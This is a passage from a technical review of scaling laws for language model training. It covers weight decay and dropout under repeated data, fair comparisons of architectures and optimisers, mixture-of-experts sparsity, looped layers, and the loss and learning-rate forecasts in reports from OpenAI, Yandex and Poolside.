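| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Gadre and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Children's stories | 16.7% | 7.9% | 18.3% |

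The new formula did best on all five published sets, but only Muennighoff and colleagues' set repeats data. Its 6 percent error on that set is still far too large for choosing between good recipes. On the children's stories, which also involved repeated passes, the older formula was much more accurate.

Bryant and Liu warn that the constants hold for only one training recipe, including its regularisation. Kim and colleagues found a best model size with default weight decay, but with tuned weight decay they found none in the range they tested. The overfitting term therefore describes the harm under a particular recipe, and stronger regularisation might remove most of that harm.

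*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) counts repeated tokens the same as new ones but adds a penalty that grows faster than linearly with both the number of repetitions and the ratio of model size to unique data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies small specialised data sets that developers repeat many times within a larger mix. It fits one power law to the falling training loss and another to the growing gap between training and test loss. Their sum, the predicted test loss, can fall and then rise, which Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot reproduce.

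Bryant and Liu avoid modelling the rise in loss during training by using the lowest loss at any point in each run. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), on models that search for relevant documents, supports this choice by reporting that the lowest loss varies much less with the hyperparameters than the full training curve. But the lowest loss can still vary a lot. Kim and colleagues also chose the best number of passes for their default recipe, and weight decay still made a difference of 0.28.

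### Weight decay as the optimiser's memory

Weight decay also matters when there is little overfitting to prevent. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight w by slightly less than one and then adds an update u:

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w_old − ηu

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, point out that weight decay in AdamW makes the weights a running average of past updates. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps, and an update from 10,000 steps ago counts 37 percent as much as a new one. They prove that if only the direction of the weights affects a network's output, weight decay matters only through this timescale, apart from the effect of the starting weights.

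Wang and Aitchison proposed keeping the timescale constant in passes through the data. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, doubling the data then means halving the weight decay. Under μP, which lowers the learning rate as width grows, doubling the width means doubling the weight decay. The best timescale was fairly stable for two kinds of image classifier and a 124-million-parameter language model. The language model runs each made about four passes over a quarter, half or all of a data set, with only one random seed.

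Bergsma and colleagues studied single-pass training with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They measured the timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size. The best τ stayed the same over a wide range of batch sizes, so weight decay should rise in proportion to batch size. But it fell roughly as the inverse square root of D/N, from about a fifth of the run at 20 tokens per parameter to about a twentieth at 320. Solving for λ gives

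λ ∝ B/(η√(ND))

If a developer quadruples the data and changes nothing else, this rule halves the weight decay, while Wang and Aitchison's divides it by four. The two rules agree when data grows in proportion to model size. Bergsma and colleagues' law also predicted the best timescale for larger runs left out of the fit, including a run with a 3.3-billion-parameter model that used 1,000 times the compute of one of the small runs.

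They recommend adjusting weight decay instead of the learning rate when the batch size changes. For a model with 610 million parameters, this gave a lower loss at six of eight batch sizes, partly because high learning rates made training unstable. But the gains were small. For a model with 111 million parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, tuning weight decay lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805, while tuning the learning rate lowered it to 2.808. A poor weight decay raises the loss only slightly in single-pass training, but with heavily repeated data it raised the loss of Kim and colleagues' largest model by at least 0.28.

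The single-pass rule also fails badly on repeated data. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model processed about 1.2 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Bergsma and colleagues' fit would give it a weight decay of roughly 0.17, but the best value was 3.2. Wang and Aitchison's rule does better. One pass took about 800 steps, so the tuned settings at all four sizes give a memory of between a quarter and half a pass. With the default weight decay and a learning rate of 0.001, the memory would be longer than the whole run. Some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues attribute to regularisation may therefore come from a shorter memory, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

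### Dropout

Dropout has no comparable role in single-pass training, because memorisation is hardly a problem when every token is new. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on grammar tests and, after fine-tuning, on question answering. Using dropout only early in training did not help either.

Dropout may still be useful when data is repeated. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested setting it to zero for the first pass and raising it with each further pass. Kim and colleagues expected dropout to improve their results but did not tune it, so their best settings may be some way from optimal.

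### Rules and remaining searches

| Setting | Single pass | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Bergsma and colleagues' rule, tested up to 3.3 billion parameters | Search at each model size |
| Dropout | None | Search |
| Number of passes | One | Up to four costs little; search for the best number |
| Settings for ensemble members | No rule | Half the weight decay and twice the passes of the best single model, with one known exception |

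When Kim and colleagues increased unique data in proportion to model size, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes over the data stayed near 16. A developer might therefore be able to tune both settings on a small model with a proportionally smaller sample of the data, then use the same values for a large one. The evidence comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

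## Comparisons of architectures and optimisers

Developers also have to choose an architecture and an optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network's parameters. Many of these choices are between kinds of design, so there is no number for a formula to predict. A developer can instead fit a scaling law to each design and compare the laws, but the comparison is reliable only if each design was tuned well.

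### Depth, width and the single law

Kaplan and colleagues could fit one law to all their transformers because a transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. They held N fixed and varied one feature at a time: the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer), the width of the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), or the balance of depth and width. The loss changed by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

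"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" plotted loss against parameter count for models ranging from 2 layers of width 128 to 207 layers of width 768. When the count excluded embeddings, the losses followed a single curve. Only models with fewer than two layers or an extreme depth-to-width ratio were clearly off it. If any reasonable shape comes close to the lowest loss for its size, the law doesn't need separate variables for depth and width.

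A difference of a few percent in loss still matters, though. In their law for well-allocated compute, loss is proportional to C^−0.050, so offsetting a 3 percent higher loss takes 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8, times as much compute.

The result also covers only one family of networks. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. LSTMs predicted early tokens in a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later ones. A law fitted to transformers therefore can't predict the loss of an LSTM with the same N.

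### Rankings that change with scale

A design with lower loss at small scale can have higher loss at large scale if its loss falls more slowly. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained about 100 models of ten architectures to look for such changes in ranking. The table gives the pretraining loss for five of the architectures at roughly 20 million, 220 million and 740 million parameters (1 billion for the largest Evolved Transformer). A higher slope means performance improved faster with compute.

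| Architecture | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Performer, which approximates attention | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 0.25 |

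The Evolved Transformer starts 0.02 ahead of the standard one and then falls behind. That lead is about as large as the variation Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds, and the Evolved Transformer had more parameters at the starting size. The convolutional network is more clearly behind, trailing by 0.03 at the smallest size and by 0.15 at the largest, where it also uses a fifth more compute.

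Tay and colleagues trained every model for 524,288 steps with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, following the recipe of a standard transformer called T5. An architecture's low slope could therefore reflect settings that suited it less well as it grew. Gated linear units, which multiply one signal by another inside the feed-forward layer, had a lower slope than the standard transformer and no longer led it at 2.9 billion parameters. Yet they are now common in large models, so the slopes from one shared recipe were a poor guide in this case.

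Models with almost the same loss also differed in ability. The largest convolutional network in the table had a loss of 1.76, and the middle-sized transformer had a loss of 1.75. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the convolutional network scored 65.6. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks require relating two pieces of text, which convolutions do poorly. Loss may therefore be a safe basis for comparing similar architectures but not very different ones.

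### Sparsity as a variable in the law

For some architecture families, researchers can add the design choice to the scaling law as a variable. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters N_tot and the number active for each token, N_act. Compute depends on the active parameters, so C ≈ 6N_act D. The sparsity S = 1 − N_act/N_tot is the share of parameters that a token does not use.

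Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted the law

L = e + a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N_tot^γ G^η)

G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. The models had 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total parameters. The fit excluded the runs with the most active parameters, and its typical error on those runs was 0.008.

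For a given total size and amount of data, making the model sparser raises the predicted loss. But it also lowers the compute per token, which leaves room for more parameters and more data. With G = 4 and 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, choosing the best total size at each sparsity gives:

| Active share | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 billion | 3.0 billion | 180 billion | 1.73 |
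| 5% | 30 billion | 1.5 billion | 370 billion | 1.63 |
| 1.5% | 70 billion | 1.1 billion | 520 billion | 1.60 |

The loss keeps falling as models become sparser, up to the sparsest in the sweep. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same pattern at budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The lowest share of active experts tested, 0.8 percent, was always the best, and the advantage of sparse models grew with compute. Sarkar and colleagues' formula has a minimum at an active share of about half a percent, but this is outside the range of their data. Their runs also determine only two of the formula's eleven constants individually, so the exact position of the minimum is unreliable.

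In practice, hardware limits how sparse a model should be. The computers have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them, so very sparse models use the processors less efficiently. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that above a sparsity of 0.96, four server nodes could not complete the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs in five days. Accounting for this limit when choosing the sparsity gave a predicted loss 0.031 lower than using the sparsest design. These results imply that a model should be as sparse as the hardware can handle efficiently.

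*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives much higher active shares, from 40 percent for a model with 30 billion parameters to 22 percent for one with 671 billion. Much of the difference arises because the paper optimises the active share at a fixed total size, where activating more parameters takes more compute. It also finds that the gains become very small near the optimum, so it recommends a range that extends to lower shares. The two formulas still conflict, because at a fixed total size and amount of data, activating more parameters always helps under Sarkar and colleagues' law but eventually hurts under the other.

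Some sweeps don't search over sparsity. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses 8 of 288 experts for every token, a choice based on published large models. Its runs used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, but the target was around 10²⁴, where the best sparsity could be different. Copying other developers' choices avoids tuning sparsity for the wrong scale, but the resulting law depends on those choices being good.

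The best split of compute between experts and attention can also depend on sparsity. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits the best ratio of expert to attention compute as a power of total compute, with exponent 0.24(1 − S)^0.21, where S is the share of inactive experts. With ten times as much compute, the best ratio rises by about 34 percent if 5 percent of the experts are active, and by about 51 percent if 25 percent are.

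### How much a repeated layer is worth

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token. Kaplan and colleagues found that such models did slightly better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but needed more compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured this trade-off with 116 training runs.

Every model applied 20 layers to each token, with two before the loop and two after it. The 16 in between were 16 different layers run once (r = 1, the ordinary model), 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. At the same width, all four designs needed nearly the same compute, but the one with eight repeats had only 31 percent of the ordinary model's parameters.

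Schwethelm and colleagues first fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each design separately:

| Repeats, r | α | β | β/(α + β) | Loss above the ordinary model at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.267 | 0.52 | – |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.365 | 0.63 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0.388 | 0.67 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.362 | 0.61 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The exponents follow no clear order, and Schwethelm and colleagues warn against comparing them. A parameter inside the loop is used r times, so N means something different for each design. The runs also cover different combinations of N and D for each design, and they determine α and β only loosely. The lowest loss at a given amount of compute means the same for every design, so the last column is a fair comparison.

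They then fitted all the runs with one law:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_rec counts the parameters inside the loop and N_once counts the rest. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding new layers, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing. The fitted value of φ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four repeats matches an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

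The exponent φ can also show where an improvement comes from. Computing gradients for only the last few passes through the loop, a common shortcut, lowered the loss but reduced φ to 0.38, so each repeat contributed less. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel signals between passes, lowered the loss and raised φ to 0.65.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the main result. Schwethelm and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes for each design at one width, and using the same learning rate for all designs raised the loss of any one by less than 0.005. They also trained two models with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the sweep. The looped model, with four repeats, ended with a loss 0.061 higher than the other model's, which is within the range found earlier.

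### Winning by better tuning

Researchers who propose a new architecture or optimiser usually tune its hyperparameters themselves but copy the baseline's from an earlier paper. The new design can then perform better simply because they tuned it more thoroughly.

Suppose a new design and an old one have identical loss surfaces. Two hyperparameters matter (γ = 2), and the good region spans losses from a to b = a + 0.5. In that region, the best of M random draws is on average 0.5/(M + 1) above the lowest possible loss. This average is 0.008 for the new design with 64 draws and 0.100 for the old one with 4. The new design therefore appears better by 0.092, which is more than the measured increase in loss from running a block four times instead of using new layers.

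Comparing two architectures or optimisers at the same hyperparameters can be unfair, because a value that suits one can be poor for the other. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser that uses only the sign of each update.

### Optimisers against a tuned baseline

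Papers on new optimisers have typically claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that a widely used AdamW baseline, based on the GPT-3 recipe, was badly tuned for a model with 100 million parameters. Changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of those claimed for the new optimisers.

"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimiser, the study changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. In one search for AdamW, doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The study ran the full search on six combinations of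 model size and data. On six more, it tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. For the largest models, it extrapolated the hyperparameters with fitted formulas.

An optimiser's speed-up over AdamW is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimiser used. No optimiser tested had a speed-up above 1.4. The best ones, including Muon, treat the parameters of each layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW and Muon had nearly the same average score on a set of benchmarks, 67.15 and 66.98 percent.

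A speed-up of 1.1 is hard to measure. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, adding 10 percent more data to the longest run at that size, 193 billion tokens, lowers the loss by only about 0.005, not much more than the search's threshold of 0.003. The speed-up is also measured in tokens rather than time, and the matrix-based optimisers can take up to 10 percent longer per step, enough to cancel the gain.

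Imperfect tuning may also explain part of the decline with size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings against a full search only for AdamW at 20 tokens per parameter. If the formulas were less accurate for Muon, its advantage would appear to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports this possibility. It reports consistent gains from matrix-based optimisers as models grow, using rules to carry tuned settings to larger models.

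The best optimiser also depends on the length of training. Muon was best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix-based optimisers, Soap and Kron, did better at 160. Rankings could also change within a run, because the loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell. Comparing optimisers before their runs finish can therefore give the wrong ranking.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a study of similar size, ranked the optimisers differently, placing two relatives of AdamW called Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since the other study's most thorough tuning used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own batches had at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix reduce the noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. The better optimiser may therefore depend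 on how many processors a developer has, since small batches cannot keep a large cluster busy.

### Normalisation before or after

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues tested whether small models could settle an old question about transformers. Normalisation layers rescale the network's internal signals to a standard size. The original transformer of 2017 applied them after each sublayer F, meaning an attention or feed-forward layer, had added its output to the running signal h. Later designs normalise the sublayer's input instead:

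Post-norm: h_new = norm(h + F(h))

Pre-norm: h_new = h + F(norm(h))

Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Its advantage is greatest in deep networks, which take a lot of compute to compare.

Lourie and colleagues ran a random search over nine settings, including the number of layers and attention heads. For pre-norm, they trained 128 configurations at each of three sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they trained 511, 512 and 128 configurations at those sizes, respectively. Excluding the extra runs for learning-rate decay, the experiment used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters.

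They made four checks before comparing the designs:

- **Was the search thorough enough?** The best losses of both designs followed the noisy quadratic distribution, a sign that the search had come close to the best settings. At 134 million parameters, the distribution fitted the best 50 percent of pre-norm runs but only the best 10 percent of post-norm runs.
- **Do larger models get easier to tune?** Good settings became much more common with size for pre-norm, but only slightly for post-norm, where many runs still ended at the same poor loss.
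- **Does equal loss mean equal ability?** It did for these two designs, but not for the convolutional networks that Tay and colleagues tested.
- **Does a scaling law appear?** Laws fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the largest one very well for pre-norm and less well for post-norm.

Pre-norm had the lower loss over the sizes tested. At larger sizes, which design had the lower predicted loss depended on how the irreducible loss, E, was fitted. When each design had its own E, the fitted curves eventually crossed, and the predicted loss was lower for post-norm. With one E shared by both designs, pre-norm's predicted advantage grew with size.

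An invented example shows why the constant term, E, decides the result. Suppose the loss is 0.70 + 0.50/C^0.1 for pre-norm and 0.65 + 0.60/C^0.1 for post-norm, with C measured in units of the largest budget tested. At C = 1, pre-norm has the lower loss, 1.20 compared with 1.25. The curves cross at C = 1,024, beyond which post-norm is better, only because its E is 0.05 lower. Small models give little information about E. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the estimates of E varied wildly.

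Sharing E is reasonable if E represents only the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for both designs, but not if one design has a limitation that scale cannot remove. The runs cannot show which is true, so the evidence for pre-norm is strongest within the tested range.

Post-norm lost at the two smaller sizes despite having four times as many draws, which makes the evidence at those sizes stronger. At the largest size, both designs had 128 draws, which may have left post-norm further from its best settings. That would make its loss appear to fall more slowly with scale than it does. Lourie and colleagues also knew which design had won in practice, so the experiment is a weaker test than a prediction about an open question.

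### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires a separate search for each design, and the number of draws should depend on the size of the difference that matters. In the invented example with a good region 0.5 wide, reducing the average search error to 0.005 takes 99 draws from that region for each design if γ is 2, and 13 if γ is 1. The comparison also needs several random seeds if the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds.

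One design may be harder to tune than another, so the same number of draws may not tune both equally well. A developer who can run only 20 trials should compare the designs after 20 draws each, and count difficulty of tuning as a real disadvantage. If the aim is to find out which design is better when fully tuned, a researcher should keep searching until more draws stop lowering the loss, even if one design needs many more draws than the other.

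Both designs should train on the same data, and the comparison should use finished runs at several model sizes and token-to-parameter ratios. Batch sizes should suit the hardware that will train the final model. The safest measure is the compute or time each design needs to reach a loss that both have reached, because it does not depend on an estimate of the irreducible loss, E.

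## Reports from large training runs, and forecasts built on them

A developer normally trains its largest model only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller runs, so nobody learns how other settings would have performed. The main evidence comes from technical reports by the developers themselves, few of whom explain how they chose the settings.

### GPT-4's predicted loss

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For a run as large as GPT-4's, OpenAI wrote, "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning", so it developed training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. It then fitted the curve

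L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. It fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For example, if a thousandfold increase in compute divided that average by four, a typical pass rate of 10 percent would rise to 56 percent. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest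 one.

OpenAI made these forecasts before it knew the results. The loss forecast covers a far larger jump in compute than the one from Hoffmann and colleagues' largest IsoFLOP runs to Chinchilla, which was a factor of about 200. But the report leaves out GPT-4's size, architecture, data, training method and compute, so outsiders cannot check the fit or reuse it. An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the recipe was well tuned, since it shows only that the recipe behaved consistently.

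### How Yandex set AliceAI's learning rate

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Russian company Yandex. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. To choose the learning rate and batch size, Yandex fitted hyperparameter scaling laws to models with about 5 and 10 billion total parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. The main training stage used 17.5 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as the longest run used to fit the laws.

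Yandex first measured the loss on documents held out from the training data. The resulting law gave a learning rate of 0.00051 for batches of 33 million tokens. To test the law, Yandex trained two models on 2 trillion tokens each, one with the predicted batch size of 16 million tokens and one with half that batch size and a lower learning rate. Halving the batch size should not have helped if the prediction was close to the best, but the model with smaller batches averaged 64.44 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 63.98 percent for the other. It was significantly better on ten of 59 benchmarks and worse on one, whereas chance alone would produce about three significant differences.

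Yandex then checked whether models with a lower loss also had higher benchmark scores. The answer depended on the text it used to measure the loss:

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If the score is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42 percent is worse than guessing. The other figures are probably too high. Yandex chose the code, for example, because it agreed with programming benchmarks. Yandex averaged the predictions from several of the best validation sets and used the result, a learning rate of 0.00082 with a standard deviation of 0.00021. That rate is 1.6 times its first estimate. The standard deviation measures only the disagreement between validation sets, not any error from extrapolating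 to 29 times as much data.

The 42 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models with the same training data and loss have similar capabilities. Models in a learning rate sweep normally share their data, so ranking them by loss should have worked. The finding may hold across a wide range of losses but be too imprecise to rank nearly equal models, which choosing a learning rate requires.

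A preliminary run at a predicted learning rate also became unstable. The outputs of the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss spiked, which had not happened in the smaller models. Yandex reproduced the failure in a model with the full width but fewer layers, and fixed it by adding a penalty on large outputs. A law fitted to the lowest points of smooth loss surfaces can't predict this kind of failure.

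### Poolside's formula and a mistaken comparison

Of the public reports that Yandex reviewed, only one gave an explicit formula for the learning rate. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models designed for programming. For the smaller one, Laguna XS.2, Poolside tested six learning rates on four model sizes and five amounts of data, from 30 to 480 billion tokens. With batches of 8 million tokens, the best learning rate was

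η* = 30,760 N^−0.4639 D^−0.2661

where N is the number of active parameters. For other batch sizes, Poolside multiplies the result by the square root of the batch size divided by 8 million. The exponent for data is close to the −0.25 that Ajroldi and colleagues measured with a fixed batch size. Laguna XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in batches of 24 million. The formula gave about 0.00055, and Poolside used 0.0005 to be safe.

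Yandex reports that this formula gives a learning rate of 0.00016 for AliceAI. Yandex doubled this to 0.00032 to roughly account for the different schedules, since Laguna's learning rate stays constant for most of the run while AliceAI's falls linearly. By this comparison, even Yandex's first estimate of 0.00051 was high.

But the formula gives 0.00016 only if N is AliceAI's 80 billion total parameters. The formula defines N as active parameters, and with AliceAI's 3 billion the result is about 0.00075, or 0.0015 after doubling. Both of Yandex's estimates are then lower than Poolside's formula suggests, instead of higher, so readers who don't know how a published formula defines N can easily be misled. The comparison doesn't show that AliceAI's learning rate was too low, because the two models differ in data and architecture and the doubling is only a guess.

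Poolside's formula also relies on long extrapolations. The longest runs in Poolside's sweep used 480 billion tokens, and Poolside estimated the best learning rates at 960 billion from fitted curves. The final run was more than 60 times as long as any run in the sweep. Poolside checked the formula against Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. The formula gave a learning rate of 0.00035, while Kimi K2's developers had used 0.0002. Poolside calls the comparison suggestive, but nobody knows whether 0.0002 was the best value.

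Some problems appear only late in training. In early experiments with a different version of the Muon optimiser, Poolside saw experts begin to fail after about 450 billion tokens, and the failure spread from layer to layer until training diverged. A sweep that stops at 480 billion tokens could have revealed this only in its longest runs.

### One run per model

None of these reports compares several learning rates at full model size and training length. A strong final model is therefore weak evidence that its settings were close to the best, since good data or a good architecture could make up for poor tuning. Companies also choose what to publish and have little reason to publicise a failed forecast.

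Yandex did make one unusual comparison between settings from a scaling law and its earlier settings. It trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one change at a time:

| Change added | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.03 | – |
| New data mix | 66.95 | 3.92 |
| New architecture | 68.61 | 1.66 |
| Hyperparameters from the scaling law | 69.12 | 0.51 |

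The last change raised the mathematics average by 3.3 points but lowered the programming average by 1.3. The overall gain of 0.51 could be mostly noise. When Poolside trained a smaller model five times with the same settings, its average score on ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. If Yandex's average is equally noisy, two identical runs would typically differ by about 0.37. The small gain may also mean that the earlier settings were already good, since Yandex had trained large models before.

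### Most of the compute goes to other work

Denain and Wu of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much AI companies spend on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock market filings from two Chinese companies and an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
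|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. That spending covered experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent on hyperparameter search. The estimates for the Chinese companies also depend on assumptions about hardware prices and efficiency. The share that MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent without its video models, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research on those models. Experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs, so they probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

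Lourie and colleagues cite these estimates and earlier work by Cottier and colleagues as evidence that experiments dominate the cost of developing models. So although scaling laws have moved much of the search to smaller models, experimentation remains a major expense. Scaling laws can still save a lot of compute on any one setting. By the 6ND rule, and assuming evenly spaced model sizes, Poolside's learning-rate sweep took about a sixth of the compute of Laguna XS.2's final run. Testing the same six learning rates at full size would have taken six times as much compute as that run. Cheaper experiments also let developers investigate more questions, which may be one reason total spending on experiments remains high.

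### Forecasts that agree near the data

Two scaling laws can fit the same small models almost equally well and still give very different forecasts for a large one. Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fit scaling laws, each time using 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, and their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, where the irreducible loss makes up more of the forecast.

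An invented example shows how this happens. Let x be the model size divided by 4 million, with data growing in proportion, and take two curves:

L₁ = 0.60 + 1.00/x^0.20

L₂ = 0.80 + 0.803/x^0.265

| Model size | First curve | Second curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.600 | 1.603 | 0.003 |
| 34 million | 1.260 | 1.263 | 0.003 |
| 268 million | 1.035 | 1.067 | 0.031 |
| 69 billion | 0.744 | 0.861 | 0.118 |
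| Unlimited | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Between 4 and 34 million parameters, the curves differ by at most about 0.003. The second has a higher floor but falls towards it faster, and over this narrow range the two effects almost cancel. Chance variation in a random search can easily determine which curve fits better, since even 128 draws from a good region 0.5 wide leave an average error of 0.004 when two hyperparameters matter.

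More draws at the same sizes reduce this noise, but the surest way to find the floor is to include models large enough for the curve to start flattening. Lourie and colleagues found that their laws worked well up to 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit, but they advise against relying on forecasts far beyond the data. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated much further. The small models used for that forecast may have covered a wider range of compute or varied less around the trend, but the GPT-4 report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

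### Predicting individual tasks

Even an accurate forecast of the loss may not say much about a particular ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 benchmark tasks from Gadre and colleagues. In the best case, the score y follows the validation loss x along a simple curve such as

y = a exp(cx) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, scores showed no trend, varied too much to extrapolate, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or fell as models improved.

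As in Yandex's experiments, the choice of validation text mattered. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on the RedPajama collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code.

The trends also differed between experiments for three of the ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues shared with another study. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 percent therefore partly reflects how researchers tested the models, and a different set of models or tasks could give a very different figure.

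Other work is more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the results. Accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but training after pretraining can change scores substantially without adding pretraining compute. A forecast of scores may therefore work for models that share one recipe but fail for finished products from different companies.

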